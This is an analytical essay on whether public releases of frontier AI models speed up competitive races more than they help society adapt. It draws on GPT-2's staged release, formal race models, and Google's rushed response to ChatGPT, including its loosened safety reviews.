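# Whether public releases of frontier AI speed up races more than they help society adapt

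## The question and what would answer it

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, an AI developer in San Francisco, released a chatbot, ChatGPT, free on the web to anyone who signed up. Carpenter (2022) reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?* that it had more than a million users within six days. By 21 December the *New York Times* had reported that Google's leadership had declared a "code red", according to Hemmadi (2022) in *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance*. Anthropic, a smaller company that former OpenAI staff had founded the year before, had finished training a comparable chatbot, Claude, that summer. According to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for *TIME*, chief executive Dario Amodei had held Claude back, partly to avoid setting off a race.

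The two companies' choices match two views of what happens when a developer releases its strongest model to the public. In one view, rivals hurry to respond, investors fund more development, and everyone takes less care. In the other, people outside the companies learn what the technology can do and start preparing while it is still weak enough to cope with. One release can have both effects, so the dispute is about which is larger, and for which kinds of release.

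### Terms

A *frontier model* is a model at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached at the time. The developer of such a model has several separate decisions to make about it:

- *Public release* means making the model available to anyone who signs up or pays, as a product, as a programming interface (a channel through which other software can call the model) or as downloadable weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone with the hardware can then run).
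- *Limited release* means giving the model, or its most dangerous functions, only to selected organisations or testers.
- *Disclosure* means telling outsiders that the model exists and what it can do, whether or not they can use it.
- *Internal use* is the developer's own use of a model it has not released, including for AI research.

A developer can use a model for months before disclosing it. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and its own staff also tested the model. OpenAI didn't announce GPT-4 until March 2023, so for about seven months the model was in use inside the company and among a few testers but undisclosed to everyone else. ChatGPT, which ran on an older model, came out in the middle of that period.

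*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2026 Anthropic published benchmark results for its Mythos model, and described a leap in the model's ability to attack computer systems, before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had already used the model widely by then.

Releases also vary in how much publicity they get. According to a press account quoted in Willison (2023), ChatGPT's launch was so quiet that many OpenAI employees did not notice it, and the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. Most of the publicity came from users, so a proposal to release models discreetly has to account for attention the developer doesn't create.

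A release also doesn't always stay in the category its developer picked. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Four things "speeding up a race" can mean

A *race* is a contest in which each developer moves faster, or takes less care, because it expects rivals to do so. *Acceleration* is how much earlier an event, such as a launch or reaching a capability level, comes than it would have without the release in question. When OpenAI assessed GPT-4 before launch, it used "acceleration risk" more broadly, to cover declining safety standards, the spread of bad norms and earlier timelines. There could be strong evidence for one of these and none for another, so it helps to assess them separately.

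Earlier product launches are the easiest to detect. Researchers can compare a rival's launch date with its plans from before the release, as recorded in memos, roadmaps or later testimony. But a company can launch a product early using a model it has already built. OpenAI (2022) stated in its launch post that the model underlying ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, most of a year before the product came out. A rival with its own finished model could respond to such a launch within weeks without advancing the state of the art.

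More investment shows up in funding rounds and in spending on chips and data centres. It has to be compared with the trend before the release, which is difficult because investors also respond to interest rates, research results and each other. Faster growth in capability is even harder to attribute to a single event. Showing it would take years of data on benchmark scores or training budgets, and a change in the trend that comes long enough after the release for new investment to fund new computers and for those computers to be used to train new models.

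Companies can take less care over safety without any change in capability, so this is a separate outcome. For example, a rival might respond to a launch by skipping two months of testing, which would bring the same model to market two months sooner without any extra investment. Evidence of this would come from the length and depth of pre-release testing, weakened company policies and reports from safety staff.

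None of the four is bad by definition. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) separates whether openness speeds up AI from whether faster AI is desirable, and argues that faster AI is mostly desirable in the short and medium term. He worries about a close race around the arrival of very advanced AI, in which a developer could win only by giving up any safety method that would slow it down. But he was writing mainly about open code and open science. A commercial launch reveals less, because rivals learn that something is possible and that people want it, but not how to build it.

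### Three stages of adaptation

*Adaptation* covers changes in law, institutions, defences, research and habits that reduce the harm or raise the benefit of a given AI capability. It is as easy to overcount as racing, because its early signs take little effort to produce. People first have to become aware of what a model can do, and a parliamentary hearing is evidence only of this step. Then somebody with authority or money has to make a decision, such as a legislature passing a statute, a school changing its exams or a bank paying for new fraud checks. Finally, the measure has to work, and a statute that nobody enforces has not reached this step.

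*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) sorts adaptation measures by the stage at which they act. Avoidance inhibits dangerous uses of a capability that has already spread, defence blocks or softens the first harm from such a use, and remedy limits the damage further downstream. For election manipulation, one of the paper's examples, avoidance might be a criminal penalty for faking a candidate's voice, defence might be a platform's removal of the fake before it spreads, and remedy might be a rule for rerunning a tainted vote. The paper predicts that some adaptation will happen by default, but that adequate adaptation will require deliberate action and considerable investment. If that is right, a release that makes millions of people aware of AI may still leave them badly protected.

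The stages also differ in what they require from a developer. Disclosure alone might be enough to raise awareness, and specialists might need only a limited release to do defensive work. The case for *public* release is strongest where adaptation depends on ordinary people using a model in ways no tester would have thought of.

### What would have happened otherwise

A release's *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the developer had released later or not at all. Usually, the same developer would have launched some months later, or a rival would have launched something similar in the meantime, though people often talk as if the alternative were no release.

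Suppose that without the release, the public would have got a comparable model *d* months later, from whichever developer came first. Suppose also that the release, by increasing competition, brings some later and more dangerous capability forward by *a* months. Society then starts learning *d* months sooner but has to be ready *a* months sooner, so its time to prepare changes by *d* − *a* months. If *d* = 6, society gains four months when *a* = 2 and loses three when *a* = 9. If a rival was about to launch a comparable model anyway, *d* is close to zero and *a* probably is too, so the release makes little difference.

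The sum counts every month of preparation as equally useful, leaves out any loss of care over safety, and assumes the release causes a one-off shift. If the release instead permanently speeds up progress, *a* is larger for capabilities that are further away. With progress 10% faster, a capability that was a year away would arrive about one month sooner, and one that was ten years away would arrive about eleven months sooner.

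OpenAI made a comparison of this kind for GPT-4. The forecasters it consulted expected that delaying the release by another six months and publicizing it more quietly would reduce acceleration. This rightly compares a release with a later one, but the results are predictions rather than observations.

A developer may still use a model it never releases. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), companies already use systems internally, sometimes for a long time before release, and may have strong reasons never to release their best future systems if those systems could speed up AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that public scrutiny often pushes companies to fix visible problems, but internal use does not attract that scrutiny. Withholding a model can therefore slow what the public learns without slowing the developer. Disclosing internal use without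 releasing the model also carries a risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company that reveals a large shift of computing power to internal use may prompt competitors to do the same.

### GPT-2: the same choice in 2019

OpenAI had weighed much of this more than three years before ChatGPT. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent paragraphs and had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI accepted in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that others could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit who could do so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

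*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction among academic language researchers, including the accusation that OpenAI wanted media attention.

OpenAI then carried out a *staged release*, publishing a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the nine months let OpenAI study each size before releasing the next and gave researchers and the public time to adapt. Meanwhile, four research organisations worked on the larger versions under a limited release.

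OpenAI held back the full-size GPT-2 for nine months, but another group made a model of that size available after about six. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a full-size version. Some laboratories had adopted staged release themselves. Then, that same month, a team at Brown University trained its own 1.5-billion-parameter copy and put the weights online (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*).

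The months did yield some adaptation, mostly of the early kind, such as awareness and several laboratories' decisions about publication. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. There was still no dependable defence. OpenAI thought a usable detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but the methods of the day were accurate only in the low to mid 90s.

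It is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm. Solaiman and colleagues found little sign of misuse, and they attributed the discussion of misuse they did find to press coverage of the original announcement. They also admit that before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish something similar, and that it mostly failed to find out how far replication efforts had progressed. This matters because, as they write, "the impact of an individual publication decision often depends on others' publication decisions". GPT-2 was also not a mass-market product, so OpenAI was weighing misuse much more than a commercial race.

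### What evidence would favour each side

The strongest evidence that releases mainly speed up races would be dated records of rivals moving a launch forward or cutting testing short, with the release as the stated reason. The case would be stronger still if spending and capability departed from their earlier trends after a plausible lag, and if no comparable launch was close at the time. A company saying it is alarmed by a competitor is weaker evidence, because it may still do what it had already planned.

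The best evidence that releases mainly help society adapt would be laws, defences or research programmes that people began because of public use, that were in place before the more dangerous capability arrived, and that measurably reduced harm. Rivals' schedules would also have to stay about the same. This side is harder to prove because a hurried product appears within months while a working defence can take years, so a count made soon after a launch will favour the view that releases speed up races.

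Models that a developer has disclosed but not released help test both views. If rivals hurry just as much after an announcement as after a launch, withholding the product does little to slow them. If governments and defenders respond just as well to an announcement or a limited release, they did not need the public launch to adapt.

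## How a release can speed up rivals

A release gives rivals some things they would also get from an announcement and others they can get only from a working product. A developer worried about speeding up its rivals could withhold the latter by announcing a model without releasing it.

### What rivals learn or gain

The simplest thing rivals can learn from a released model is that it can be built. A company deciding whether to spend a year and a large computing budget on an approach has to allow for the chance that it won't work at all. A working example removes most of that risk, even if it reveals nothing about the method. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that states have reason to hide even a proof of concept, because it can draw in competitors. One of their cases is Sputnik, the first satellite. The United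 States knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated its progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. After the Soviet launch in October 1957, he pushed the delayed American project forward, and the first American satellite launched about four months later.

Disclosing what a model can do, without releasing it, speeds up rivals nearly as much as a release if they believe the disclosure. Rivals can test a released model themselves within minutes, but for an unreleased one they usually depend on the developer's own account.

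Customer demand for a product is harder to prove with an announcement. Benchmark scores don't show how many people will use a chatbot or what they will pay for it. Even OpenAI's staff far underestimated demand for ChatGPT, so a rival with only a technical paper would probably have done no better. A limited release to paying companies gives rivals some evidence of demand, such as what businesses will spend, if the terms become known, but only a public release tests mass demand.

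A company may respond to a rival's release to protect an established product, as Google did when a chatbot seemed able to replace some web searches. The company may already have a similar model that it has held back to protect its sales or reputation. Once customers can switch to the rival, holding back no longer protects sales, so the company will probably launch its product earlier. An announcement alone is a weaker threat because customers can't switch to a product they can't use, although investors can react the same day.

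Publishing the methods behind a model saves rivals the work of discovering them. Bostrom argues that if every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can work close to the state of the art. As a rough indication of how much time a rival's methods can save, Emery-Xu and colleagues report that spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two. Copying still takes time and effort, which leaves the originator with a short lead. The help to rivals here comes from disclosing methods, which is separate from releasing a model. A developer can publish a paper without releasing a model, or sell access to a model without publishing its training methods. Downloadable weights are an intermediate case because they give rivals a working model to study and modify, but not necessarily the method for training it.

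Rivals can also learn from a model through *distillation*, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. A rival sends the teacher a large number of questions, collects the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. This can be much cheaper than developing the same skills independently. But the student learns mainly from what somebody thought to ask, and imitating the teacher does not by itself show how to surpass it. Distillation is therefore more useful for catching up with the leading models than for improving on them. It needs a large supply of outputs, which an announcement doesn't provide and a release limited to trusted customers mostly cuts off. A developer with a public product can forbid distillation and close suspicious accounts, but some distillers will look like ordinary heavy users.

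Finally, a release can speed up its own developer. Sales pay for chips, and users' conversations show where the model fails and can become training material. An announcement alone might attract investors, but it doesn't bring in sales or conversations. Rivals who expect the developer's next model sooner may hurry too.

A very popular release could also slow its developer's research until the developer buys more chips with the revenue. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, so serving customers leaves less for research. Gan leaves service revenue out of what the labs try to maximise, so we can't tell from the model whether the revenue speeds up research more than serving customers slows it.

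An announcement can therefore show rivals that a capability is feasible and, if the developer chooses, how it was achieved. Evidence of mass demand, large volumes of output, sales revenue and user data all depend on people using the model. These channels can change what developers know about each other, how far apart they are, and how much they want to win. Formal models of races treat these three effects separately.

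### A model of a race to build the first advanced AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that several later ones build on. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.

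The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters a lot compared with risk-taking, because cutting corners can add at most 1 to a team's score.

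Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. They do this for three levels of information, and in each case they also work out the average probability of disaster:

- *No information.* Teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. Each chooses *s* = µ/(*en*), or 1 if µ is at least *en*. The risk is 1 − *s*.
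- *Private information.* Each team knows only its own capability, *x*. It chooses *s* = *x*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1, where *K* = *en* − *e* + 1. The risk is 1 − µ*n*/((*n* + 1)*K*) if µ is below *K*, and *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.
- *Public information.* Every team knows every capability. The most capable team wins and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The risk is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ is below *e*. Otherwise it is that same expression plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ).

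Suppose that, in the public case, two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and an enmity of 0.5. The lead is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and has a score of 0.5. The other team could match that score only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, and winning at that level would be worth 0.2 to it. Conceding would give it a payoff of 0.5 with probability 0.4, which is also worth 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake.

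If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.5, its score would have been 0.4. Its rival could then have won with a safety level just under 0.3, which is worth more than the 0.25 it would get by conceding. So 0.4 is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving its rival a reason to compete, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

The same formula gives these results for other leads:

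| Lead Δ | Leader's safety, *e* = 0.5 | Chance of disaster | Leader's safety, *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.50 | 50% |

Now suppose that *e* = 0.5 and the leader has a lead of 0.4 when it releases its model. The other team uses distillation to cut the lead to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 60%. The leader still wins and is as capable as before, but it takes less care because its rival is closer.

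The comparison between levels of information is less straightforward. For two teams, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| µ | *e* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is safest in every row when teams have no information about skill. Whether private or public information is safer depends on how much skill matters (µ) and on the enmity between teams (*e*). With private information, only weak teams take big risks, so a reckless team wins only if every team is weak. With public information, a reckless team can win if the top two teams are close in skill. As skill becomes more important, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close, so public information is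 more dangerous at µ = 2. When skill matters less and enmity is low, public information is safer.

Adding teams also raises the risk in the public case. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the risk is 42% with two teams and 67% with five. So a launch that persuades new companies to enter could increase the risk even if the existing racers learn nothing from it.

The model doesn't represent time, though, so cutting corners can't make anything arrive earlier. Of the four meanings of "speeding up a race", it covers only the loss of care. It also compares a world where every team knows everything with one where each team knows only about itself. A product launch matches neither case, because it mainly reveals one developer's position, and that developer may have a better system it hasn't released.

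### When revealing progress is dangerous and when it is calming

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the rest of the model for a race between two states but let the score affect only the odds. A state's score, *k*, is its capability minus its safety level. Its chance of winning is exp(*mk*) divided by the sum of exp(*mk*) for both states, where *m* is the race's *decisiveness*. At *m* = 0 each state has a 50% chance, at *m* = 6 a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65% of the time, and as *m* approaches infinity the best score always wins.

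In simulations with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is above about 6, and safer below that. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. When *m* is low, a small lead doesn't settle the race, so close rivals gain little by cutting safety, and the drop in competition between distant rivals has the larger effect.

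The leader from the worked example shows both effects. If it knows only its own capability of 0.9, it chooses a safety level of 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. It lowers that level to 0.4 if it learns that its rival is at 0.7, and raises it to 1 if it learns that its rival is at 0.3, because its lead is then large enough for it to take full care.

A real leader might not use such news so well. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's account that the American atomic bomb project kept taking unnecessary risks after it had become clear that Germany would lose the race, though they also cite Albert Einstein, who had urged work on the bomb but later said he would have done nothing for it had he known that Germany would fail.

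A laggard that learns it is far behind may give up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of states deploying risky technologies, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. Very hostile rivals may behave differently. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise earlier work in which a wider gap raised the risk when enmity was high and lowered it when enmity was low. *The IAEA Solution* describes a more deliberate way to keep a laggard from racing, a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

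Historical cases suggest that revealing capabilities can either speed up a race or slow it down. In 1957 Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States quickly built up its own arsenal. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 such missiles, compared with its own 40, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented this buildup. By the same logic, a public release could calm rivals who had feared a more capable model.

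Secrecy seems to have helped South Africa build nuclear weapons without setting off a race with its rivals, who didn't know how far behind they were. The country assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990.

These cases illustrate the theory but test it only weakly. Khrushchev's boast and the Sputnik launch came in the same month, and Sputnik flew on a Soviet intercontinental missile. That makes it hard to separate the American reaction to the successful demonstration from the reaction to uncertainty about what else the Soviet Union had.

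How decisive a race is also depends partly on what rivals believe. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing fission results. As the uncertainty shrank, American spending and secrecy grew. A striking AI release could have a similar effect if it convinces rivals that more spending reliably brings more capability. They would then treat the race as more decisive, whether or not it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can add needless risk in this way.

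Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may make the race worse. Openness about methods can produce the close race he worries about. Suppose a safety method takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is ready. A developer with a one-year lead can do the work and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead would lose its lead by doing it.

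He also suggests a way to reduce enmity. Developers that expect to share in the benefits even if a rival wins have less reason to put speed before safety, so openness could partly offset the closer competition if it makes promises to share those benefits more believable.

Revealing progress is most dangerous when the racers are close, a small lead is likely to settle the outcome, and each would hate to see the other win. It is more calming when the gap is large and nobody is desperate to close it, or when rivals had imagined something worse. Commercial AI doesn't clearly fit either case. Customers can switch to a better model later, which makes any one launch less decisive, but developers who think the first very advanced AI will settle everything may act as if even a small lead were likely to decide the race.

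### Newer models with a clock

Unlike older models of AI races, those from 2026 let developers choose how fast to go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that each choose a development speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

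When this risk is low enough, the firms race. When it is high enough, always racing is no longer stable, and they can keep pace with safety instead. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The difference in earnings between the two choices can be small. In one of the paper's examples, a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing throughout, and 0.3396, about 1.5% less, by slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again.

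Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its AI system. A longer delay lets a firm that stops holding back build a bigger lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing, in which both firms hold back, can therefore last only if the delay is short enough. This favors showing progress promptly, whereas in the older models ignorance was safest. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so information lets each one check that the other is holding back. But information doesn't make them start holding back, and both may still race, whatever the delay. Deployment in this model reveals a firm's progress, earns it money and creates risk all at once, so the model can't be used to tell whether disclosing progress without a release would work as well.

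Gan considers three labs during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the prospects of all three, and a lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of a commercial prize. Under a common rule, labs accept a month's delay if it reduces the cumulative hazard (the total danger over the period) by at least 0.25%. Racing labs accept it only if the reduction is at least 8.3%, and competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that figure. Racing labs get through the takeoff in 18 months, compared with 69 under the common rule.

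If every lab published all its capability findings at once, the labs in Gan's model would slow to the pace of the common rule. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research because that research would advance every lab equally. Bostrom's worry about published methods concerns partial openness, which brings rivals closer but still lets one come first. Gan argues that real releases fall short of the ideal because findings come out late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish.

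A commercial launch is even further from that ideal, because the developer shares a product but keeps the findings. If the launch also convinces labs that arriving early wins the market, it gives them more reason to race. When Gan doubles the effect of early arrival on the odds of winning, the labs put as much computing power as they can into research and finish in 14.6 months, compared with 29.4 months when the effect is halved. The scenario is illustrative, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three racing labs would finish in the assumed 18 months. The results show how such a race could respond to a change in incentives, but they aren't estimates of any real launch's effect.

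Racing is inevitable in only some of the newer models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a country whose capability lead makes it likely, but not certain, to win, and argues that self-interest could still push countries towards a moratorium.

### The argument in premises

The case that public releases make AI development less safe by speeding up races has three premises:

1. A public release gives rivals information or resources that they would otherwise have got later or not at all.
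2. Rivals respond by going faster.
3. Developers that go faster are less safe.

The main objection to premise 1 is that rivals would soon have learned most of the information anyway. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and competing laboratories often work on the same ideas, as the replications of GPT-2 showed. Bostrom adds that if very advanced AI is still far off, anything a developer reveals now would probably have spread by the time a close race became dangerous. That weakens the case against early releases much more than the case against late ones. Rivals would find it harder to gauge demand without a launch, but another company's launch would also reveal it. The premise is therefore strongest when the developer is well ahead and its rivals doubt that there is a market.

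Premise 2 fails if rivals give up or are already going as fast as they can. The labs in Gan's model can put at most 95% of their computing power into research, so once they reach that limit, stronger competition can't speed them up. Rivals also don't always match each other's pace. When one of the three labs slows down slightly, the others keep the same speed in the main scenario and speed up when the prize is smaller.

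On the other side, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the contest between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country that pauses for safety loses ground to a rival that doesn't. Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that either side could be right, depending on how dangerous the firms think the technology is and what they expect of each other. Establishing premise 2 therefore requires evidence of what rivals actually did, not just theory or forecasts like the ones OpenAI collected for GPT-4.

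The older models can't support premise 3, because they assume it. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from capability to get a team's score, so in their model taking more care always slows a team down. There are independent reasons to expect some trade-off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that developing advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier, and that a race would take time and resources away from safety research. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the chance of success as 1 − exp(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ sets how quickly that research raises the chance. If λ were 0.1 a year, ten years of research would give a 63% chance of success and five years would give 39%.

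But some safety work also makes a product better. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the Armstrong model, pointed out that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. A company whose customers need reliable software may do some of this work even when it is in a hurry.

A deeper objection is that extra months help only if people learn something useful in them. In Gan's scenario, if safety knowledge didn't grow, slower development would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. A release might help people learn faster by letting outside researchers study the model. Gan doesn't model that effect, but does calculate what happens when safety research becomes 25% more productive. The racing labs speed up in response, but the chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 66%.

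## How rivals responded to ChatGPT and later launches

Google is the best case for studying whether a launch changed a rival's plans. It had its own chatbot before ChatGPT appeared and had rejected several proposals to release it. Reporters later obtained memos and recordings from the months after ChatGPT's launch, so we can compare what Google did with its earlier plans.

### Google before ChatGPT

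Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, started the chatbot Meena as a side project. It became LaMDA after another researcher, Noam Shazeer, joined him. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* article from March 2023, the team wanted to release Meena in 2020, at least in a limited form. Google's leadership refused, saying it didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021 to found a chatbot start-up, Character Technologies.

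Google seems to have been moving slowly towards a release in 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google fired that year after he claimed its LaMDA model was sentient, said the company had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May conference but decided against it when his claims became controversial internally. In August Google let consumers try a restricted version in an app called AI Test Kitchen. Lemoine also said Google had planned a full release for the end of the year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a reprint of a *Washington Post* article. He is the only named source for either plan, and he had fallen out with the company.

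Other people at Google gave no sign of an imminent launch. About four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a research leader there, told the Associated Press that it wouldn't be responsible for Google to lead the way in letting people mass-produce AI content without controls. Asked whether Google wanted to do that, he said "no, not at this stage" (Fortune, 2023).

### The "code red" and Bard

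Google's executives were still urging caution two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. At a company-wide meeting in mid-December, employees asked whether ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity", according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, replied that wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google than for a small start-up, so the company was moving more conservatively.

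The *New York Times* reported the "code red" the following week but didn't say when management had declared it. Google may already have been reorganising when Dean spoke, rather than suddenly reversing course afterwards. At the meeting, he and chief executive Sundar Pichai also hinted that Google might launch similar products in 2023.

Grant and Metz's report drew on a memo and an audio recording. Pichai had redirected the work of many groups. Until a conference expected in May, staff from research, Trust and Safety (which deals with harmful uses of Google's products) and other departments would help develop and release AI prototypes and products. Some of these were image generators, so Google was responding to more than one OpenAI product. Google was still considering precautions, and one idea, according to Li in *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*, was to limit prototypes to 500,000 users.

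The most direct evidence that ChatGPT prompted Google's response is an internal memo quoted in CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors*. According to the memo, managers had asked the LaMDA team to prioritize a response over its other projects "as a result of ChatGPT". Some employees were to stop attending unrelated meetings. By late January, staff were testing a chatbot called Apprentice Bard.

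On 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced Bard. Pichai (2023) wrote in *An important next step on our AI journey* that "trusted testers" would get it first and the public in the coming weeks. Bard ran on a small version of LaMDA, a model Google had first shown almost two years earlier.

Besides ChatGPT, Microsoft probably influenced that date, because it was due to present a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, the next day. Google then showed more of Bard at a Paris event it had originally scheduled to discuss regional search features. Google said it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement about the technology.

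Google's advertisement for its chatbot Bard showed it making a mistake about which satellite had first photographed a planet outside the solar system. Reuters' *Google AI chatbot Bard offers inaccurate information in company ad* (2023) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value on 8 February, after the mistake and Google's event in Paris disappointed investors. The mistake suggests that Google prepared the advertisement carelessly, but we can't infer from it how well Google had tested the chatbot, which was not yet public. The fall in the share price shows how much pressure Google was under to catch up.

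Google opened Bard to some members of the public on 21 March, almost 16 weeks after ChatGPT's launch. In 2025, Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). If he meant a few months after ChatGPT's launch, Bard may have come out about when Google would have launched a chatbot anyway, but if he meant a few months after Bard's launch, ChatGPT brought it forward by that long. He also said that Google's chatbot still had "a lot of issues" when ChatGPT launched, so Google may have released a worse product sooner than it otherwise would have.

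The memo and the reorganisation are evidence that the race sped up in the first of the four senses, an earlier launch, though they don't show how much earlier. They don't show faster progress in capability, because Google moved people to products based on a model it already had. Some of those people came from research, so the response may have slowed other research for a while.

### Google's safety reviews

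There is better evidence that Google took less care. In January 2023, the *New York Times* described an internal presentation about a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", under which the staff who check that products are fair and ethical would approve them more quickly. Product teams would also carry out some reviews themselves, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT had prompted these changes. *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the newspaper's account and argues that competition was eroding safety. It also reproduces a tweet in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase" and that it was disappointing to see this happen in six weeks.

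The most detailed account of what followed ChatGPT's release is *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of an April 2023 *New York Times* investigation. Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, met the executives who reviewed the company's most sensitive technology and told them to fast-track AI projects. This comes from a recording in which Jen Gennai, who ran Google's Responsible Innovation group, described the meeting to her staff. She added that some executives had said they would maintain safety standards.

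In March, two members of Gennai's group assessed Bard and recommended blocking its release. According to two people familiar with the process, Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. She disputed this, saying that she had corrected mistakes in their assessment and added further risks, and that the reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether Bard should go ahead because it was an experiment. Google said it had released Bard only as a limited experiment because of these debates.

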